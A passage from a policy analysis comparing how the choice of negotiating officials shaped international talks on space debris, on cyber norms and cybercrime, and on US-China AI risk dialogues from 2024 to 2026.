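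The American proposal brought debris into the disarmament forum. It restricts only tests that break up a satellite, and leaves governments free to own anti-satellite missiles or to develop jammers and lasers. Other countries can check compliance fairly easily, because their radars will detect the fragments. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests* gives the danger from debris as a reason for that country's own pledge. The pledge is stricter than the civil guideline, which tolerates a test at low altitude. India's 2019 test, at around 300 kilometres, might meet the guideline but would break the pledge.

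Each forum could deal with only part of China's 2007 anti-satellite test. Delegates in Vienna could discuss the altitude at which fragments stay in orbit for centuries, but not why China wanted the missile or what it would accept in exchange for giving it up. Diplomats in Geneva were free to discuss the missile, but the definition of space weapons they were arguing about did not cover it.

Since 2022, working groups have tried to connect the disagreements about weapons and behaviour. One considered voluntary norms, such as not threatening another country's satellites, and ended in 2023 without an agreed report. The General Assembly then approved two overlapping groups, reflecting a split between countries that preferred norms and those that preferred a treaty, and later replaced both with a single group. According to UNODA's timetable, that group has 40 days of meetings between 2025 and 2028.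 Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) reports that its first session, in April 2025, bogged down. Jessica West, a Canadian researcher on space security, saw only cautious progress that July. The group met for a third time in July 2026 and still has two years to produce recommendations.

### Who may talk to China

American law also restricts which officials may take part in talks with China. Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, written by Representative Frank Wolf, in 2011 over concerns about national security and human rights, and has renewed it in annual spending laws. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to work or coordinate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors.

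NASA can make an exception if it consults the FBI and certifies that the activity will not risk passing sensitive technology or information to China and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights violations. It must send Congress the agenda and the names of the main participants at least 30 days in advance. That notice period is far too long for a new collision warning, which may come only days before two satellites pass. Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) explains that multilateral work remains legal. NASA's engineers can therefore meet Chinese engineers more easily at COPUOS than in bilateral meetings.

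The amendment does not mention the State Department, which led the American delegation when the two countries opened a civil space dialogue in Beijing in September 2015. China's space agency led its delegation. The lead agencies were not counterparts, but the Americans still had expertise because NASA took part. The agenda included debris, Earth observation and space weather, according to *U.S., China Hold First Civil Space Dialogue Meeting* (2015).

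Arms-control officials had a separate channel. Rose, then an assistant secretary of state, and Wang Qun, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department, held the first space security talks in Washington in May 2016. They too discussed debris, along with ways to avoid miscalculation. Debris therefore came up in both channels, which is evidence against the claim that the lead agency determines whether a risk is discussed.

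The lead agencies may still have affected what each forum did about debris. The civil side planned an expert workshop on debris and satellite collisions, according to Space Foundation's *The View From Here* (2016), while the security side agreed to explore confidence-building measures. That September, during President Obama's visit to China, the two governments promised to cooperate more closely on debris. Rose did not consider the resulting fact sheet a major development.

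A change in how the two countries exchanged collision warnings comes closer to a direct test. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns other operators when they might collide. Until 2015, its warnings to China went through the Chinese foreign ministry. The two governments then set up a direct link between the American military's space operations centre and a technical institute in Beijing. Only the officials handling the warnings changed, while the subject and both countries' leaders stayed the same. Rose says the old route was not the most effective and the new one gave China more timely warnings. But he gives no figures for the time saved, and as one of the officials responsible for space diplomacy he had reason to think well of the change. Even if he is right, the new link did not require either government to give up anything important.

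The link did not prevent later misunderstandings. In late 2021 China complained to the UN that Starlink internet satellites, operated by the American company SpaceX, had passed dangerously close to its space station. The US government replied that China had never contacted it about the danger and that the satellites had not come close enough to pose a risk. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* also reports that Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, complained that "political and legal reasons" had long limited the agency to crude exchanges with its Chinese counterpart. NASA would email that it planned to move its satellite and ask China not to move its own, and often got no reply. In one case China moved its satellite anyway, but there was no collision.

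On 1 October 2025 China's space agency contacted NASA to warn that two of their satellites might collide. It asked NASA not to manoeuvre its satellite and offered to move its own. Drew said that this had never happened before. The Wolf Amendment was still in force and the same two agencies were involved, so a change of lead agency cannot explain the new behaviour. China was launching large satellite networks and had more to lose from a collision. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* points out that China had also become better at tracking objects in orbit. Both explanations fit the rival view well because they concern China's interests and abilities.

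American policy has since moved towards tighter limits on contact with China. In May 2026 a House committee called for stricter enforcement of the Wolf Amendment and questioned some projects that it considered multilateral in name only. A proposed rule would in effect extend the amendment's limits to all federally funded research, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026.

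### Did the civil forum succeed because its rules were cheap?

COPUOS has produced two sets of guidelines that cover debris, while the disarmament forums have produced a resolution that Russia and China opposed. The type of delegate might explain the difference, but the COPUOS guidelines were also voluntary and mostly cheap to follow, so governments might have accepted them whoever negotiated them.

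The committee's history supports this second explanation. The last treaty COPUOS produced was the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Space agencies and lawyers have therefore been no better than arms controllers at producing binding rules in recent decades. Governments also seem less willing to follow the guidelines when that is expensive. Bringing down a used rocket stage takes fuel, and China has recently left more of them in orbits where they will stay for more than 25 years.

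Even easy measures are not always carried out. Sharing an email address takes little effort, and guideline B.1 has called for it since 2019. Yet an Amazon official estimated in 2025 that about 1,500 working satellites passed through the orbits planned for the company's own network, and that Amazon had contact details for only half of them. The recommendations that failed in June 2026 were meant to help with this.

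Voluntary rules can also fail to win agreement on the military side. Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) note in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that the 2022 resolution is not legally binding. China and Russia still voted against it. A promise to stop testing anti-satellite missiles would restrict a weapon that they might want to improve, whereas it would not restrict Lithuania, which has no such missiles.

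In Vienna in 2007, Russia and China accepted a guideline on deliberate destruction, which said governments should avoid creating long-lived debris. In the later New York vote, they rejected a ban on destructive missile tests. The Vienna setting may have made agreement easier, because the guideline treated a missile test as one of several sources of debris and did not single out a rival's weapon. But it also allowed tests that a government considered necessary, and relations between the major powers were much better then. The guideline did not stop Russia from carrying out a test in 2021 that created more than 1,500 trackable fragments.

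The exception for necessary tests probably explains the agreement better than the engineers' presence. The engineers had more influence over the technical rules. Arms-control diplomats would have had little reason to think about leftover fuel in a used rocket stage, even though emptying the tanks is one of the simplest ways to prevent an explosion.

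## Moving the same subject between offices: cyber negotiations

Governments have moved talks about hacking between offices unusually often. The United Nations assigned state conduct in cyberspace to one committee and cybercrime to another. The US State Department has reorganised its cyber diplomats several times since 2011. The United States and China held talks through three channels between 2013 and 2016. Because much of the subject stayed the same while the officials changed, cyber diplomacy is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the lead agency matters.

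### Two committees at the United Nations

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, took up the subject in 1998 after a proposal from Russia. Small groups of government experts, mostly security diplomats, did the detailed work. In 2013 a group that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 another group, chaired by Carlos Perez of Brazil, added 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in peacetime. The American expert was Michele Markoff, from the State Department's cyber office. Christopher Painter, who ran that office, described some of the norms in testimony printed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy in an Era of Growing Threats* (2018). Under these norms, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or computer emergency response teams, and they should assist when another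 state asks for help with certain attacks.

The Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions, took up cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly approved another Russian proposal, to write a cybercrime treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, an Algerian diplomat, chaired the negotiations, and many delegations included prosecutors and justice officials. The State Department's law-enforcement bureau led the American effort, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024.

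| | State conduct | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | First (disarmament) | Third (social and human rights questions) |
| Main question | What should governments refrain from doing? | What should governments punish, and how should their police cooperate? |
| Main result | 11 voluntary norms in 2015 | A treaty that binds the countries that ratify it |
| Mostly left out | How to investigate and prosecute offenders | Attacks by governments themselves |

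The contents of the treaty and the norms fit the professions of the officials who negotiated them. The treaty requires members to outlaw hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence also apply to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no hacking was involved. Investigators would find this useful, but human rights groups feared that governments would use it against dissidents. The norms contain almost nothing on evidence, although one is that states should cooperate against criminals and terrorists online.

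Neither text deals well with a ransomware gang that a government protects. Prosecutors can ask for the suspects, but the government will probably refuse. Diplomats can complain that it has ignored a norm, but the norm is voluntary. Neither text bans ordinary espionage, because the major powers all spy and want to continue. The choice of delegates can't explain this omission, since both texts share it.

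Russia wanted binding rules in both committees but got them only in the one on cybercrime. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russian delegates were still asking for legally binding agreements on state conduct in July 2026. One reason may be that prosecutors are more comfortable with treaties, since extradition usually needs a legal basis. But there are at least two other explanations. The cybercrime negotiators could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, whereas a single expert could block a report on norms. Western governments had also accepted binding rules on cybercrime long before, in the Budapest Convention of 2001, which had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Those governments had no such treaty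 on state hacking and mostly didn't want one.

The expert groups also show that results can vary greatly even with similar officials. The group that followed the 2015 success had the same type of members, and Markoff again represented the United States, but it ended in stalemate in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyberattacks.

Both processes have continued in 2026. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the temporary groups on state conduct. Its members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair in March, despite Russian complaints about the procedure, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT* (2026). The forum's agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weak defences. It held its first full session from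 20 to 24 July, and UNODA lists meetings of the forum's specialist groups from 7 to 11 December.

The division between the committees has also become less strict. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), cites ransomware and attacks on hospitals as reasons for cooperation. Criminals are often behind both, yet the EU promoted cooperation against them in a forum that grew out of the disarmament committee. As with orbital debris, the forum's origins did not keep a pressing problem off its agenda.

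The cybercrime treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 countries signed. The United States did not, but it has not ruled out signing later, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Germany signed in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Azerbaijan's ratification in April, and Viet Nam has also ratified. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

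### The State Department's cyber office

The State Department has placed its cyber diplomats under almost every kind of senior official who might plausibly supervise them.

| Date | Change | Who supervised the cyber diplomats |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | The department creates the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues | The secretary of state |
| Summer 2017 | The department closes the separate office and moves its work | The head of the economic bureau |
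| Mid-2018 | The cyber diplomats begin reporting informally elsewhere | The under secretary for arms control |
| April 2022 | The department creates the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy | The deputy secretary of state |
| July 2025 | The department divides the bureau | The under secretary for arms control for security, and the under secretary for economic growth for digital policy |

Painter led the original office for six years and left in July 2017. Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, then gave its work to the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, whose budget rose by $5.5 million, according to CyberScoop's *Tillerson to officially eliminate cyber coordinator office*. A department official defended the move as a way to join cyber policy with digital economy policy, The Hill reported in *State Dept insists cyber a priority despite office closure*.

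Painter told Congress on 6 February 2018 that the new home, an economic bureau, was too narrow and would struggle to give full attention to military cyber operations, deterrence, terrorism or internet freedom, because "everyone is to some extent a prisoner of their perspective". This is close to Miles's law, and Painter had long experience of the problem. But he was also defending an office that he had built and Tillerson had just closed.

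On the same day, Tillerson (2018) sent Congress a plan for a larger cyber bureau that would still report to the under secretary for economic growth. The top item was a group of countries that would punish states for malicious hacking. Next came strategies against particular adversaries, responses to serious incidents, and better detection and defence abroad. Economic subjects, such as data flows and radio spectrum, appeared further down, although trade and data should have come first if the reporting line determined the agenda.

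Tillerson's list is good evidence against a simple link between where an office sits and what it discusses, but it was only a plan, and Congress had influenced it. According to FCW's *House passes bill restoring State cyber office* (2018), the House of Representatives had voted to restore a senior cyber office less than three weeks before he sent the list. He was writing to the committee behind that bill, so he had a reason to emphasise security.

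Tillerson lost his job in March 2018, and the department changed direction under Mike Pompeo. That June, officials compared four options for handling cyber issues: assigning them to the economic side of the department, the political side, or the arms-control side, or dividing them between arms control and economics. They chose to divide them. In June 2019 the department told Congress that it would create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies under arms control, with 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million. The digital economy would stay with the economic bureau.

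Eliot Engel, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blocked the plan because it left out economic interests and internet freedom, according to The Hill's *House Democrat places hold on State Department’s move to establish cyber bureau*. Critics had earlier opposed giving the work to an economic office because it might neglect security, and now they opposed an arms-control office because it might neglect other issues. They clearly believed the choice would change what diplomats worked on, but they supported this with experience and argument, not measurements.

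In September 2020, GAO objected that the State Department had not consulted the other agencies that work on cyber diplomacy. The department replied that it was unaware of those agencies consulting it before they reorganised their own cyber offices. Pompeo approved the bureau anyway on 7 January 2021, two weeks before leaving office. Later that month, GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021) also concluded that the department had not shown that it used data and evidence to justify the plan. The department had itself warned in briefing slides that two under secretaries might find it harder to coordinate and agree on common positions. Officials answered that the cyber office had reported informally to the arms-control side since mid-2018 without such trouble, but GAO could not confirm this with other bureaus.

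The Biden administration dropped Pompeo's plan and created the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, after consulting the other agencies. Its three policy units covered security, communications networks and digital freedom. Love-Grayer reports that it had 108 positions and about $24 million a year. Its officials thought the bureau's higher rank had reduced bureaucratic obstacles and drawn more interest from senior colleagues, though they had a reason to favour a change that raised their own standing. A separate technology envoy's office handled most AI work, and its acting head, Seth Center, attended the 2024 Geneva talks.

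### Did the agenda change?

Nobody has published figures on how much time American cyber diplomats spent on each subject before and after these moves, and by April 2025 GAO had not assessed the 2022 bureau's progress towards its goals. The best public evidence is therefore the diplomats' work at the United Nations, which changed surprisingly little.

In late 2018, with the cyber office now reporting informally to arms control, the United States sponsored another UN expert group on state conduct, and Markoff again represented the United States. In May 2021 the group agreed on a report that reaffirmed the 2015 norms and explained them in more detail. By then Markoff had worked under the secretary of state, the economic bureau and the arms-control side, and had kept promoting much the same approach to international law and voluntary norms.

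Some of this continuity is probably because the same expert kept the job and the staff took their knowledge and contacts with them. If so, a government that moves AI talks to another office but keeps the same experts may see less change than one that sends people from a different agency. Changing offices would also probably have little effect at the UN, since the General Assembly had already defined the subject. The moves may still have changed smaller meetings that left fewer records.

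When Tillerson closed the office, Fidler argued in *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy Requires More than an Office* that keeping it would make sense only if the White House treated cyber diplomacy as a priority, and Fidler thought the White House did not. On this rival explanation, the closure was more a sign of low interest than a cause of it.

### The 2025 division and AI

Secretary of State Marco Rubio's 2025 reorganisation looks more likely to affect what diplomats discuss, because it changed the staff as well as the supervisors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department dismissed between nine and 11 people from the cyber bureau, including five of the eight who worked on relations with particular countries and regions. The security unit moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats on the arms-control side. The unit for internet governance and technical standards stayed in the cyber bureau, which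 moved to the economic side. The department effectively closed the digital freedom unit and dismissed all five civil servants in the technology envoy's office.

Painter predicted "turf wars and uncoordinated and ineffective policy", while the department said it was removing duplicate and outdated offices. No published measure yet supports either claim. If American cyber diplomacy does weaken, the loss of experienced staff may be a bigger cause than the new reporting lines. The Senate confirmed Adam Cassady as ambassador for the smaller cyber bureau in August 2026, but Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, thought it unclear how much influence the post still had.

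The Bureau of Emerging Threats also deals with AI. DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) that the bureau counters "malicious uses" of AI, promotes American standards of AI security and penalises adversaries who misuse AI systems. A job advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, also emphasises threats from adversaries' use of new technologies.

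These descriptions cover misuse, but neither mentions loss of control. An official could still raise it as an AI security issue, and a short public description does not list everything a bureau does. But a diplomat whose job is to counter adversaries has a much clearer reason to bring up a Chinese hacking campaign than an accident at an American laboratory.

### Three channels between Washington and Beijing

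The United States and China changed their channels for cyber negotiations faster than the State Department changed its offices, and they did so while Barack Obama and Xi Jinping were both president.

| Channel | First meeting | American leads | Chinese lead | Main agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Working Group | July 2013 | Painter, for the State Department | Dai Bing, foreign ministry | Commercial theft and rules for state behaviour | China suspended it in May 2014 |
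| High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime | December 2015 | Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson | Guo Shengkun, minister of public security | Criminal cases, requests for help and network protection | Guidelines for requests, a hotline and a joint exercise |
| Senior Experts Group on norms | May 2016 | Painter, for the State Department | Wang Qun, foreign ministry (arms control) | International law, norms and confidence-building | No published agreement |

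Weeks before the diplomats' working group first met, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American electronic spying. American diplomats wanted to distinguish spying for national security, which they considered normal, from stealing companies' secrets to help competitors. Chinese officials did not accept the distinction. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended the group in protest.

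A different set of officials made the breakthrough. In the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi was due in Washington, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, with a team that included police and state-security officials. After several days of talks, the two sides had outlined an agreement. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of business secrets to give its own companies a commercial advantage.

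Meng's authority probably helped. A foreign ministry can pass on a complaint about hackers, but Meng supervised some of the services that employed them. Still, the diplomats had raised the same complaint two years earlier, so changing the officials did not put commercial theft on the agenda. The threat of sanctions and Xi's wish for a successful visit better explain why China gave a different answer. Painter credited a long campaign of diplomatic pressure, including work with other countries whose companies had lost secrets.

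The leaders created both the crime dialogue and the experts' group at the same summit, and decided roughly what each would discuss. Police and homeland-security officials then worked on investigations, while diplomats worked on norms. These subjects matched the officials' expertise, but the officials had not chosen them.

The choice of channel may have affected how officials described hackers' theft of more than 20 million people's personnel files from the US government. American officials suspected Chinese intelligence. After the first meeting of the crime dialogue, Xinhua reported that investigators had found the theft to be a criminal case and not a state-sponsored attack, but American officials continued to blame the Chinese government. A dialogue about crime gave Beijing a way to discuss the theft without admitting responsibility, which would have been harder in a meeting about how states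 behave.

The crime dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016, while the experts' group had apparently met only once. Police had cases, requests and a hotline to work on, which gave them reasons to meet again. The experts had harder questions and less time before Obama left office.

### Did the 2015 agreement reduce Chinese hacking?

The most widely cited figures come from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The rate had fallen by about 90% in two years.

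The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes: Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. Xi was also trying to stop corruption, and soldiers who stole secrets for private buyers were an obvious target. The agreement may have reinforced a change already under way, since some of the sharpest decline came in the summer of 2015 as Xi's visit approached.

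CrowdStrike, another security company, published less encouraging evidence in October 2015. It reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, all technology or pharmaceutical companies, in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day, 26 September. Both security companies could be right, because CrowdStrike counted attempts it had blocked, while FireEye counted successful break-ins.

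Neither count measures compliance well. A security company sees only some networks, and skilled hackers may have become harder to notice. It is also hard to tell from a break-in whether the hackers wanted to help a Chinese company, which the agreement prohibits, or Chinese intelligence, which it does not. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had reduced its hacking at first but was by then well outside the agreement.

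The agreement seems to have had some effect for a year or two, mostly as part of a larger pressure campaign. It never covered the hacking that now worries American specialists most. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, 2026) describes a Chinese effort to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war, including by attacking critical networks. The experts' group on norms was the channel best suited to that subject, but it had achieved the least.

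### Why the moves are hard to interpret

Almost every move followed a change of government. Tillerson acted in Donald Trump's first year, the Biden administration created the 2022 bureau, and Rubio divided it after Trump returned. The threat also changed. Two very destructive attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017, and in 2021 ransomware shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Any government would probably have given cyber security more attention after these events, whichever office its cyber diplomats worked in.

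The informal change of mid-2018 isolates the effect of a new supervisor better than the other American moves, because the president and much of the staff stayed the same. American policy at the UN continued afterward, which is fairly good evidence that a new supervisor is not enough to change a negotiating agenda. But Pompeo had just replaced Tillerson as secretary of state, and an informal change may have had less effect than a permanent one.

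Reorganisations also tend to change an office's instructions. Under the 2019 plan, the new bureau was not supposed to work on the digital economy. If its diplomats had then ignored trade, they would have been following their mandate, and nobody could have told whether the habits of arms controllers had also played a part. The difference between mandate and habits matters to a government deciding who should discuss AI, because it can quickly add loss of control to an office's mandate, but changing what the staff know and notice may take years.

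The 2025 reorganisation may eventually provide a better test. It put the law-enforcement bureau, which led American work on the cybercrime treaty, under DiNanno, who also oversees the diplomats who work on state conduct. One under secretary is now responsible for both subjects that the UN divided between its committees. If American delegates start treating state-protected ransomware gangs as a single problem in both forums, the shared supervisor may be part of the reason, although the growth of ransomware would also give them good reason to.

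## The US-China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have moved their talks about AI from one set of officials to another, much as they did with talks about hacking. Six meetings between May 2024 and November 2026 provide most of the public evidence. Officials held two, in Geneva and New York, and the presidents held the other four.

The two governments usually issued separate accounts of the talks. Both have confirmed the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the plan for a dialogue and the incident channel, but most other details come from only one government.

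| Meeting | Who led | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center; Yang Tao | Safety, and misuse "including by the PRC" | Risks in general, the UN's role and a protest against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden; Xi Jinping | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same, in a joint statement |
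| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump; Xi | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, with no topics |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent; He Lifeng | "Shared risks" and an incident channel | Unspecified AI issues |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump; Xi | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | An incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump; Xi | Guardrails, and humans in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |

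### Geneva, May 2024

Before the Geneva meeting, a senior American official told reporters that the talks would cover the technical risks of AI, especially advanced systems, and would not aim for an agreement. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the official also said the Americans would object to the Chinese military's growing use of AI. The American agenda included both risks shared by the two countries and a complaint about China.

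Chhabra and Center were technology officials, while Yang ran a regional desk. Yang's delegation also included the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese foreign ministry had passed over its arms-control department, which normally negotiates on global AI governance. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, inferred that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, like earlier talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. This is plausible, but the inference is based largely on the choice of lead agency, so it isn't evidence of how that choice affected the talks.

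Neither readout mentioned loss of control or evaluation. The American one accused China of misusing AI, but a spokesperson did not explain how (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs guessed that the accusation concerned surveillance, disinformation and human rights, while the briefing before the meeting had pointed to military uses. The Chinese side protested about restrictions in return and asked for the UN to lead AI governance.

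Four people who attended later described the agenda differently in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published by the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials found loss of control "a bit abstract" and tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

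If this is right, the delegations spent time on loss of control in Geneva even though no published text named it. A comparison based only on readouts would have missed that discussion.

The account has weaknesses. It appeared two years after the meeting, and the newspaper did not identify the four people or their nationalities. The one participant it quoted by name, Daniel Remler, had led AI policy at the State Department. A Chinese delegate might say that the Americans had dismissed a legitimate complaint about chips. Remler also doubted that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. If he was right, calling the danger academic may have been a bargaining position.

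Later writers disagree about how technical the American team was. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives a similar account and calls the meeting a mismatch. But the Asia Society says the dialogue was staffed through generalist diplomatic and National Security Council channels that lacked both technical capacity and authority over advanced models.

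These writers may be describing the same people by different standards. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology, so they seem technical compared with the head of a regional desk, but their offices did not test models. The Chinese team included science and industry officials, so descriptions of it as political are incomplete. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts were pointing out at the time that Chinese companies already had to carry out safety evaluations. Some of Yang's delegation may well have known a good deal about testing, but they were not leading it, and a lead who wanted to discuss restrictions might have given them little to do.

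The accounts also conflict about what the meeting covered. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military applications, but neither readout mentions weapons. The American official had promised a discussion of advanced systems, and the four participants recalled a discussion about runaway AI.

If China's arms-control department had led the Chinese delegation, the conversation might not have changed much. The department also handles export control, and Chinese officials had objected to American chip restrictions well before Geneva. Its diplomats handled international negotiations on AI, so they might have been slower to dismiss loss of control, but this is a guess. As at the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958, one side had come for a technical discussion and the other had a larger political complaint, which a different Chinese delegate would still have had.

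### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security.

The statement comes close to a commitment, though a weak one. MacCarthy and Schonander note that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each government thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

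The wording is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times described an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But the statement leaves room for a lot of AI in those systems, since a president could rely on AI to interpret radar signals and still decide personally whether to launch. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

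The statement also does not directly address loss of control. A government that deliberately let a machine decide on a launch would be ignoring the statement, but it would not have lost control of anything. A faulty system that misled a human commander might be consistent with the statement.

AI Safety in China, a newsletter, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this statement, but the evidence is mostly that the dialogue came first. Reporters had asked about a similar pledge before Geneva, and the American official had declined to discuss its chances, so the idea did not come out of the meeting. Sullivan also recalls that Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed to believe in private that AI required some form of cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans. The presidents probably deserve more credit for the statement than either delegation does.

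The dialogue then lapsed. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue it, but found the new team "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. The Asia Society says it lapsed mainly because the people running it did not come from institutions with technical capacity and authority. But a new president who saw little need for talks on AI could have ended a well-staffed dialogue too. American and Soviet naval officers, who had practical work to do together, kept meeting through much worse relations, but their governments still wanted those meetings.

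### How the Treasury came to lead

After Trump returned to office, official contacts about AI mostly concerned export controls on chips and access to computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That changed in spring 2026. On 7 April, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart the talks.

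The Los Angeles Times reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent met the leaders of America's top banks about the banks' vulnerabilities and afterwards advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. The White House then assured companies that any review would be voluntary. Bessent's support for model testing thus grew out of concern about bank security, which fits the theory that officials notice the dangers closest to their department's work.

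Bessent got the China talks for other reasons too. A senior official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were "the point guys on China". Bessent had also helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and private companies trusted him. The Treasury led the administration's AI talks with China, but it did not lead on AI everywhere. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, led AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina.

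Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Before the visit, an American official said the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take. Aesop Academy (2026), a weak secondary source, adds that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in preliminary discussions. It lists the proposed subjects as unpredictable model behaviour, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open models by non-state actors. If it is right, unpredictable model behaviour, a risk close to loss of control, was on the list from the beginning.

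In public, Bessent mentioned only misuse. He told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". In Geneva, the Americans had complained about misuse by China, which gave Chinese officials reason to resist the subject. Misuse by non-state actors was easier to discuss because both governments had reason to fear criminals and terrorists with powerful hacking tools. This focus also suited Bessent, who was worried about banks.

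The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue, but it did not name any topics. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had earlier called for a "race to the top" on safety, which could include much more than non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to set guardrails while competing, but that the United States wanted some.

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Semafor found that opinion did not divide neatly along party lines. Some people who saw value in the talks still distrusted China, while others thought talking could backfire.

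Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it started after about eighteen. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the small committee at the top of the Communist Party. Beijing instead sent He Lifeng, who was already negotiating with Bessent on trade. The two were far better matched in authority and background than the leads in Geneva had been, although neither came from an agency that tests models.

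### New York and Washington, September 2026

Shortly before the New York meeting, Bessent described a wider agenda in a statement to Curi and Caputo. He said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and ways to stop the two countries' systems from splitting apart. The talks would cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Curi and Caputo's sources expected several hours on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues, with junior officials perhaps continuing the work the next day.

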